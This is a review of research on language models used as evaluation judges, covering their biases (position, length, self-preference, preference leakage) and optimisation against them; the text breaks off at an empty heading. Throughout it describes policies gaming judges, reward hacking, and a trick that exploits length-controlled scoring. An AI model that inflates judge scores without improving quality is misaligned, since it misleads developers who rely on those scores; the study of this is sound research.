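# Optimising against a metric judged by a language model: inherited bias, gaming, and the evidence for combining metrics

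## How a language model becomes a metric, and what it means to optimise against it

An LLM-judged metric is an evaluation score given by a large language model (LLM) rather than a human rater or a fixed formula. This model, the judge, receives a question, another system's answer and instructions on what to look for. It returns a number, a preference between two answers, or an accept or reject decision. The system's score is the average of these verdicts over a test set. Developers use such scores to compare systems. Many also use them to change systems, by choosing which of several answers a user receives, deciding which version of a prompt to keep, or rewarding the system during training. This second use creates a problem because a system can raise its score either by doing the task better or by producing more of whatever the judge overrates.

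### Forms of judging

Older automatic metrics for text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *From Generation to Judgment*, that these metrics perform poorly on open-ended tasks, where two good answers may share hardly any phrases. Human readers can judge such answers, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of spreadsheets, slide decks and other professional work, experts took over an hour on average to compare deliverables. The benchmark's automated grader was faster and cheaper, and these advantages are most of the reason the use of language models as judges has spread.

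*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, describes three ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so twenty systems make 190 pairs. Single-answer grading avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Developers can also add a rubric to the prompt, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge checks one by one.

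Whether the judge has a correct answer to compare against matters more than the format. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes judging with an answer key, where the judge only has to decide whether a response agrees with the known answer. A reference-free judge has to assess the response without that help. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on ten maths questions, showing it the candidate answers in both orders. Under the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 had written that reference itself, without seeing the candidate answers. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are thin evidence for a failure rate, but they show that a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a judge even on problems it can solve.

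### Agreement with human raters

Researchers have usually justified trusting a judge by its agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues measured this agreement on the first turn of MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts in 85% of cases, while two human experts matched each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice.

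More recent figures vary widely with the task, so a judge that is "about as consistent as a human rater" can be a nearly perfect measure or a rather poor one. On GDPval, a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, against 70.8% between experts, and did worse on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, reports 96.2% agreement between its judge and humans and 99.8% between humans, but on pass/fail criteria that its developers had filtered for factual, quantitative and structural requirements. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where raters decide whether a response violates a rubric, reports 86.7% between judge and humans and 88.9% between humans. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which gives partial credit on business cases, found human and automated scores within ten points of each other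 only 40% of the time, and two human scores 46.7% of the time. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which sorts models' replies to user disagreement into fine categories, reports a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between humans.

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one direction. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged answers from four frontier models. It matched human labels on 90 to 93% of the answers and ranked the models in the same order as the humans did. But it reported a higher share of complete answers than the humans did for all four models, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

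### Selecting, rewriting and training

Measuring with a judge leaves the outputs unchanged, while optimising against one uses its verdicts to determine which outputs appear next. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three places where optimisation can act: the selection of outputs, the text of the prompt and the weights of the model.

Selection usually means best-of-n. The system draws n answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Patwardhan and colleagues did this with n = 4 and a GPT-5 judge when they tried to improve GPT-5's deliverables. Selection doesn't change the model, but a larger n makes rarer answers more likely to appear, including some that the judge gets wrong.

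In prompt revision, a person or another model rewrites the system's instructions, runs the new version on a set of tasks and keeps it if the judge's score goes up. The new instructions then apply to every later input. Anyone can read them, though their effect on behaviour may be hard to predict.

Training updates the weights of the policy, the model being optimised. Two algorithms recur in the experiments. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. It makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. A judge can supply the pairs. In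 *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) has a model judge its own answers and trains it to favour those it accepted over those it rejected.

Researchers measure how far any of these methods has moved a policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For outputs y drawn from the new policy, it is the average of

log [ probability of y under the new policy ÷ probability of y under the old one ].

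The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they behave identically. Training objectives often subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence to keep the policy close to the starting policy. For best-of-n, Wahi cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so selection moves the output distribution only slowly as n grows.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made this distance the standard measure. Its experiments optimised a policy against one reward model, a model trained to output a score, and checked the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. As KL grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. DPO and its relatives train no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization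 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their results fit the same kind of curve, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. That paper measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so its check was itself a language-model judge. Distance is also only a rough guide to harm. Wahi constructs a case in which the score overstates quality less for the policy that moves farther, because that policy moves away from the output that the scorer overrates.

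### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the metric was meant to measure. Bias is the part of the score that depends on other features of the output, such as length or self-praise, and it recurs whenever they appear. Noise is the part that varies randomly between verdicts.

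Averaging over more items reduces noise but not bias. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the noise on each item has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the bias averages 0.05. The noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02 over 100 items and 0.002 over 10,000, but the bias is 0.05 in both cases. When two systems are compared, the bias cancels if it is the same for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the models. Optimising one of the models against the judge is an obvious way to make those error rates differ.

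An optimiser keeps whichever output the judge scores highest, so bias causes harm when it varies among the outputs the policy can produce. If the judge adds the same bonus to every output, the ranking does not change and, as Wahi points out, no harm follows. Suppose one answer has quality 0.70 and no bias, and another has quality 0.60 and a bias of 0.20. The judge scores them 0.70 and 0.80, so the worse answer wins. Noise can also flip a choice, but it changes with each verdict and favours no particular feature over many training steps, whereas bias favours the same feature every time, so that feature becomes more common in the policy's outputs.

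How much of a gain in score is real depends on the spread of each term. If the three terms are independent and normally distributed, selecting on the total raises each in proportion to its variance. When quality and bias vary equally among the candidates and noise is negligible, half of the gain is real. When the candidates are all about equally good, nearly all of it is bias. Quality still rises in this model, but by less than the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends heavily on the assumption of normality. If the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that a few outputs get hugely inflated scores, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality.

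### Acceptance and accuracy

When the judge only accepts or rejects, two rates describe its errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong. Correct outputs make up a fraction of all outputs equal to the accuracy, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them; wrong outputs make up the rest, and it accepts a fraction FPR of those. Hence

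acceptance = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Its acceptance rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × accuracy, which equals the true accuracy only at 75%. Weaker systems look better than they are and stronger ones look worse: a system that is right 20% of the time gets 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 87%. Solving the identity for accuracy gives a correction,

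accuracy = (acceptance − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR),

with both rates estimated from outputs that humans have labelled. In one of their cases, getting the confidence interval below ten points takes about 200 labelled examples even when the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs; with fewer scored outputs the interval is wider.

The correction works as long as the two rates stay constant, but optimisation can change them. In an invented example with the same judge, the policy answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. Training then leaves the number of correct answers unchanged but makes the wrong ones more plausible, which raises the FPR from 0.3 to 0.7.

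| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 360 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 54% | 40% |
| After training | 360 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 78% | 40% |

The score has risen by 24 points, but the policy is no better. The judge-truth gap, acceptance minus accuracy, has grown from 14 points to 38. Correcting the score with the old rates makes the estimate worse, because (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 gives an accuracy of 80%, twice the true figure.

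Error rates shift with the model under test, even without optimisation. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compared the wrong answers that a larger and a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave to competition maths problems. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The paper concludes that developers must measure a verifier again whenever the generator changes, and every round of training changes the generator.

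### Goodhart's law and the evidence for gaming

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, two of which appeared earlier. Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary loss from selecting on a measure that correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach drafts basketball players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where the correlation held. This happened in the invented example, where the wrong answers no longer resembled the answers used to test the judge.

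The evidence of gaming is a score that rises while an independent measure of the same outputs does not. A rising score alone is not enough, and neither is a biased judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sets a stricter test, reserving the word overoptimisation for cases where true reward strictly falls. That seems too narrow for practical use, since a system that has learned only how to score higher has already made the metric useless. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised a judge's pass rate on the reasoning behind a verdict from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

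The independent measure must not share the weakness that the system may have exploited. New questions scored by the same judge will expose a system that memorised the old ones, but they will miss a shortcut that works on that judge for any question. A second judge may miss it too, because it may share the first one's mistakes. Zhou's experiments use an answer key that the judge never receives and that is not used in training. This is about as independent as a check can be, but it only works for questions that have an answer key. Essays and business plans have to be checked by human raters or some other imperfect measure.

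## How a judge's preferences change evaluation results

Even when a developer uses a judge only to compare finished systems, not to optimise them, any feature that the judge overrates can put the systems in the wrong order. Some of these features are superficial, such as an answer's length or its position in the prompt. Many judges also rate their own model's answers higher than other judges do.

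### Position, length, format and tone

Researchers isolate a judge's preference by changing one feature of an answer, keeping its content fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. This test is cleanest for position, because the researcher can show the judge two identical pairs of answers in opposite orders. If the judge picks a different answer the second time, the cause must be the order or noise.

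Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, ran this test on 20 models, using pairs of answers that two other judges had scored as about equal. For pairs in which the judge had written neither answer, they designated one as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. Because the choice of target was arbitrary, a judge that ignored position would choose it both times in about 50% of pairs. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 43% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42%, but Kimi K2 Thinking did so in only 11% and Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B in less than 1%. Order has the most room to matter when answers are about equal. But even on pairs with a large gap in quality, Kimi K2 Thinking and Llama 3.2 3B picked the better answer only 51% of the time, so under this prompt they barely distinguished better answers from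 worse ones.

A common remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins both times, and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Randomising the order also works over many items, because it turns the bias into noise that favours no system.

To test whether a judge prefers longer answers, researchers can ask one model to answer the same questions briefly and in detail. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each system's answers with its own. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise. This test doesn't completely isolate length, since a longer answer can hold more useful information. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*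 (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on clinical text, in which they paired long answers with questions the answers didn't address, and the long answers still scored highly.

Ansari and colleagues also recently estimated the size of the effect. They had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Each doubling of an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale. In simulated patient consultations, which the judges saw at several lengths, the gain reached 3.00 places. These figures come from comparing answers that happened to differ in length, adjusted for the question, judge, writer and position. Some of the extra length probably improved the answers, so 1.31 places is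 better treated as an upper estimate of the bias.

To test whether formatting affects a judge's scores, a researcher can turn a bulleted list into prose, or the reverse, and check that the edit kept every claim. Dubois and colleagues include the presence of lists among the spurious cues that help automatic judges agree with human raters. Wording can also matter, and Wahi gives an example of a prompt that scored higher by using the judge's vocabulary. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite a set of research proposals in one common style before any judge scored them, which reduces the influence of style but does not measure it.

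Researchers can edit tone in the same way, by making an answer more confident or adding praise for the user while leaving its claims unchanged. Chae and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues (2025) in which both the sentiment and the length of an answer swayed judges. Tone is harder to separate from quality than order is, because changing the tone can change how good the answer is. In a medical answer, for example, unfounded confidence is a fault, and so is hedging on a settled fact.

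### When a bias reverses a ranking

A judge's preference for longer answers does not always distort a comparison. A hypothetical judge scores answers out of 100 and adds 3 points for every 100 words beyond the first 200.

| | Quality | Words | Length bonus | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 | 200 | 0 | 72 |
| System B | 68 | 400 | 6 | 74 |

Suppose a judge gives longer answers a bonus. System A is better than System B by 4 points, but B writes 400 words and gets a bonus 6 points larger than A's, so B scores 74 and A scores 72. If A also wrote 400 words at the same quality, it would score 78 and correctly rank first. In general, the ranking reverses when the worse system's bonus exceeds the better system's by more than the difference in quality.

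In the AlpacaEval results, asking a model for more detail changed which of two models ranked higher. With their standard prompts, Mixtral 8x7B had a win rate of 18.3% and Claude 2.1 had 15.7%. An instruction to give more detail raised Claude 2.1 to 24.4%, well ahead of Mixtral with its standard prompt. When Mixtral received the same instruction, it reached 24.6% and led again by 0.2 percentage points.

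Developers rarely give every system the same instructions about length, and they can gain a higher score by encouraging longer answers. A team that tunes its model on AlpacaEval, or on a judge with similar preferences, will tend to produce longer answers than a team that ignores the benchmark. How much each model's score gains from length then depends on how hard its team has optimised.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

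Dubois and colleagues tried to correct AlpacaEval's scores for the judge's preference for longer answers. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the system's answer to the baseline answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The corrected score estimates what the win rate would have been if the system's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

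They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's existing verdicts. It predicts the probability that the system's answer wins as

logistic [ model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term ],

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The model term is how much the judge prefers this system to the baseline overall. The instruction term allows for the difficulty of each question, since a system may be close to the baseline on recipes and far behind it on code. In the length term, φ is the strength of the length preference, which the regression estimates separately for each system. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so going from short to medium matters more than going from long to very long.

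The correction then sets the length term to zero, recomputes the probability for every instruction and averages the results. Suppose that for one instruction, the model and instruction terms add up to −0.7 and the length term is +0.6. The predicted probability of a win is logistic(−0.1), or 47.5%, with the length term and logistic(−0.7), or 33.2%, without it. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, in that a system compared with itself gets 50% and swapping the system and the baseline turns 40% into 60%.

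Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Over 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between two rankings, from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The evidence that the correction reduces manipulation is stronger. Changing the instruction about length moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

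The correction also changed the leaderboard. Before it, a version of the small open model Mistral, which Snorkel had trained with DPO and which used best-of-16 selection, led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers almost twice as long on average. With length controlled, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues regard this as consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, although the leaderboard alone can't show how they came to write long answers.

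The method corrects only for preferences that someone has suspected and included in the regression, though it can include a term for lists or any other measurable feature. Removing the length term may also remove deserved credit, because the regression cannot distinguish padding from additional useful content. Comparing the results with Chatbot Arena will not reveal any bias that judges share with the people who vote there. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because human raters also preferred longer answers.

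Length-controlled win rates can still be gamed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one trained Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length instructions it was given. Dubois and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit the correction by cutting nearly all of a system's answers to a few characters and keeping only the strong ones at normal length. The short answers lose almost every time, the regression attributes those losses to length, and the correction compensates for them. In their test, this raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the gain but still left the score at 12.2%.

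### Self-preference and answer quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare their own text with other models' text on tasks such as news summarisation. Models could often recognise their own output, and those that recognised it better also favoured it more.

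A judge that prefers its own text may be choosing the better answer. If a model writes the better answer in 70% of pairs, a perfect judge would choose that model's answers 70% of the time, whether or not the judge was the same model. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Panickssery's design in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. When judges give scores, general leniency can also look like self-preference. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% on AlpacaEval, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large was 4 to 10 points more generous than GPT-4 Turbo to the three other systems it scored against the baseline, so self-preference explains at most part of the 13-point difference. All the judges that Dubois and colleagues tried ranked the systems in the same order.

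Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that much self-preference is legitimate. They had all their judges assess the same set of models on tasks with known correct answers. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of this preference matched a real advantage in accuracy. The paper calls self-preference harmful only when a judge prefers its own answer even though that answer is objectively wrong, which happened mainly where the judge was bad at the task.

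A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be doing so because it wrote that answer. It tends to answer wrongly on problems it can't solve, and on those problems it may accept a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes when another model's answers replace them. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant against this baseline, but they held 89.6% of the total self-preference by probability. A judge's inability to solve the problem can therefore account for many of the reported cases, but not for most of the measured effect.

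### Judging outputs that are known to fail

Tasks that a program can check allow a direct test of a judge's bias, since nobody has to decide which answer is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two such benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden unit tests. Twelve models produced answers, then judged whether each answer, including those from the other models, met each requirement or passed each test.

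The analysis covered only requirements and tests that an answer had failed. Each judge's self-preference ratio is its false-positive rate on its own answers divided by its average false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio controls for general leniency, which raises both rates.

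On IFEval the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The ratio varied much more on code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failed test when the code was its own, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was 6 times as likely. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model, whose confidence interval included 1. A ratio of 20 can sound worse than it is, because GPT-5 got 97% of all its verdicts on code right, and when errors are that rare, a few can produce a large ratio.

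One explanation for GPT-5's ratio is that strong programmers make subtle mistakes, which any judge would find hard to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them and recomputed the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the other three. The difficulty of spotting its mistakes therefore explains part of the effect, but not most of it. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which shows no clear preference.

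Chen and colleagues' argument explains why a strong model often ranks itself first and is often right to do so. It can't explain these results, because the ratio includes only failed outputs. The quality of the code is therefore not the reason GPT-5 passes its own broken code more often than other models' broken code.

On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared answers in pairs than when they scored answers one at a time or checked them against a list of requirements. This comparison covered only the open models because of the cost of running the others. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges recognise their own answers more easily when they see them next to a competitor's.

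### Holding quality fixed without an answer key

Most uses of a judge have no answer key, so researchers need another way to hold quality fixed. Ansari and colleagues keep the answer the same and change the judge. Each of their eight models ranked all eight answers to each clinical question, with no names attached and in random order. For any one answer they then calculated

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

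The answer's quality is the same in both terms, so it cancels. A positive result means the writer ranks the answer higher than the others do.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. Correcting for presentation order left the average unchanged. The bias was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges put the same answers at about 4.7. A benchmark that used GPT-5.6 Sol as its only judge would therefore place that model's answers near the top instead of in the middle.

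The same data show why simpler measures can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, which looks like extreme favouritism, but the other judges also ranked those answers best. They placed Opus 5 at about 2.0 on average, so it could raise itself by only about one place, and its rank bias of 0.97 was close to that limit. Scores can also hide favouritism, because a judge that marks everything strictly can give its own answers low scores and still rank them first. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

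Ansari and colleagues did not have finished physician ratings to compare with the judges' rankings, so their measure shows that the writer and the other judges disagree in a consistent direction, but not which of them is right. A model that treats citations as essential will include them in its answers and reward them when it judges, and some physicians may also consider them essential. Chen and colleagues' argument holds up best in this form. Anyone comparing systems still has much the same practical problem, because the ranking depends on which model does the judging.

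Pombal and colleagues found smaller shifts on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. They used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference and subtracted each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, overrated itself the most, by 10.9 points. Weak judges from other families also overrated it by 3 to 5 points, so a good part of the 10.9 points probably isn't self-preference. However, the reference includes judges from all the model families, which pulls it towards their preferences and makes the bias look smaller.

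Yang and colleagues measure self-preference using pairs of answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, in both orders. Self-preference is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the target rate described above for pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a target rate of 43.4%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs against a target rate of 42.2%, so it favoured other models' answers by 23 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

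This finding of widespread negative self-preference conflicts with the medical results, and weaknesses in the method may account for some of the difference. When the two scoring models scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that counted as equal. If they consistently underrated one model's answers, that model would appear biased for choosing its own answers. Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline to remove the effects of order and of general tastes in style and length. But the baseline averages over many other writers, so a judge that likes lists and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

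Koyama and colleagues also found self-preference in image captioning. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjustment for how generous each judge was and how well each writer scored overall, each model rated its own captions above the average the judges gave them. Because the adjustment puts all scores on a common scale, the result shows the direction of the bias but not how many points it would add to a benchmark score. Many of the twelve are small models from 2024 and 2025.

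### Recognising the text or reading the label

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for self-preference. The recognition account, which goes back to Panickssery and colleagues, is that a judge rates its own text higher because it recognises the text as its own. The familiarity account, which Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that a judge prefers text with low perplexity, meaning text it can easily predict. Its own text usually has low perplexity, but text by others may too. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference tracked a judge's ability to recognise its own output, and the length of the output, more closely than it tracked perplexity.

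Chae and colleagues separated authorship from writing style by having models choose story elements from a fixed list instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 elements from 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Although every model chose from the same sentences, their habits were recognisable enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

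In the raw scores, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections above the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the judges rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

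Labels had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and showed them to it again, described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of these descriptions were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's, while the true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's. The effect was weaker on the restyled research proposals, where the "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale but lowered the scores for feasibility, so it doesn't make judges more lenient on every criterion.

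Ansari and colleagues got a different result. Showing the name of the model behind each medical answer reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. The two experiments used different labels, which may explain the conflict. "Your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas a product name does so only if the judge can recognise the name as its own.

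The two experiments suggest that blind self-preference depends mostly on the text itself. It was large in the medical answers, where each model wrote in its own way, and absent from the story selections, where the wording was fixed. The two tasks were quite different, though, and a choice of story elements may be too weak a signal for a judge to recognise. Still, removing names from a prompt will not remove most of the bias, because the names were already hidden in the medical study and the bias there was 1.22 places.

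### Preference leakage

If a judge responds to features of its own text, it should also favour other models that share them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models trained on synthetic data that the judge itself had generated, a form of this bias they call preference leakage. A developer may well create this situation without noticing, by using a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, because this is cheaper than paying people, and then using the same large model to evaluate the result. The smaller model has learned to write somewhat like the judge, and its score will reflect that as well as any improvement at the task.

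Leakage is harder to detect than self-preference because the judge and the system under test have different names and may come from different companies. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reveal it, and neither does checking that no model judges itself. The clearest test is to train two copies of the same model on data from two different teachers and have each teacher judge both copies. If each teacher rates the copy trained on its own data higher, the difference can't come from one copy being better.

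Judges seem to favour models that share their origins, even when the two are not directly linked as teacher and student. Koyama and colleagues found that models in some families favoured one another's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that this happens because the models reuse components and have overlapping training data, but they did not test this by changing either one. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it can't separate a preference for related models from a preference for the judge's own answers.

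A judge does not always favour other models from its own company. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points lower than expected from its general leniency, while it overrated itself by 4.6 points. Pombal and colleagues point out that most current models are probably related to some degree, through shared data or training on one another's outputs. If so, the models they treat as unrelated are partly related, and their ratios are likely to understate the bias.

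### Reducing self-preference

The evidence is mixed on whether asking a judge to reason before it answers reduces its bias. Chen and colleagues found that long written reasoning reduced harmful self-preference on their tasks. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when they increased the reasoning effort of their judges. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, asking for an explanation first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

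Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison. Their judges chose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of these choices won overall. The idea is that a familiar style may sway a general impression more easily than it sways judgements on specific criteria. Across the four strongly biased models they tested, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by much less in the other three. The judges remained about as good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones.

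Developers can also average scores over several judges, which reduces the weight of any one model's preferences, although Pombal and colleagues found that some self-preference remained even in a panel of five. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. To prevent leakage too, developers would have to keep that family's outputs out of the training data. Dietz and colleagues warn that some bias may persist even then, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

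## What a trained model takes over from its judge

During training, a judge scores only the policy's answers to the training questions. Users ask the finished model other questions, so a mistake by the judge matters to them only if its effect carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that this depends on whether the mistake concerns a single answer, such as accepting the wrong date for one battle, or a kind of question, such as rejecting most correct answers about medieval battles. When the mistake concerns a kind of question, the policy can recognise that kind in questions it has never seen.

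*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, separates random errors from systematic ones, which correspond to noise and bias in a judge's score. Under GRPO, random errors scale the training signal by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate but give the policy no pattern to learn, whereas the policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type. Two judges with the same overall error rate can therefore produce very different models.

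### A choice between answering and abstaining

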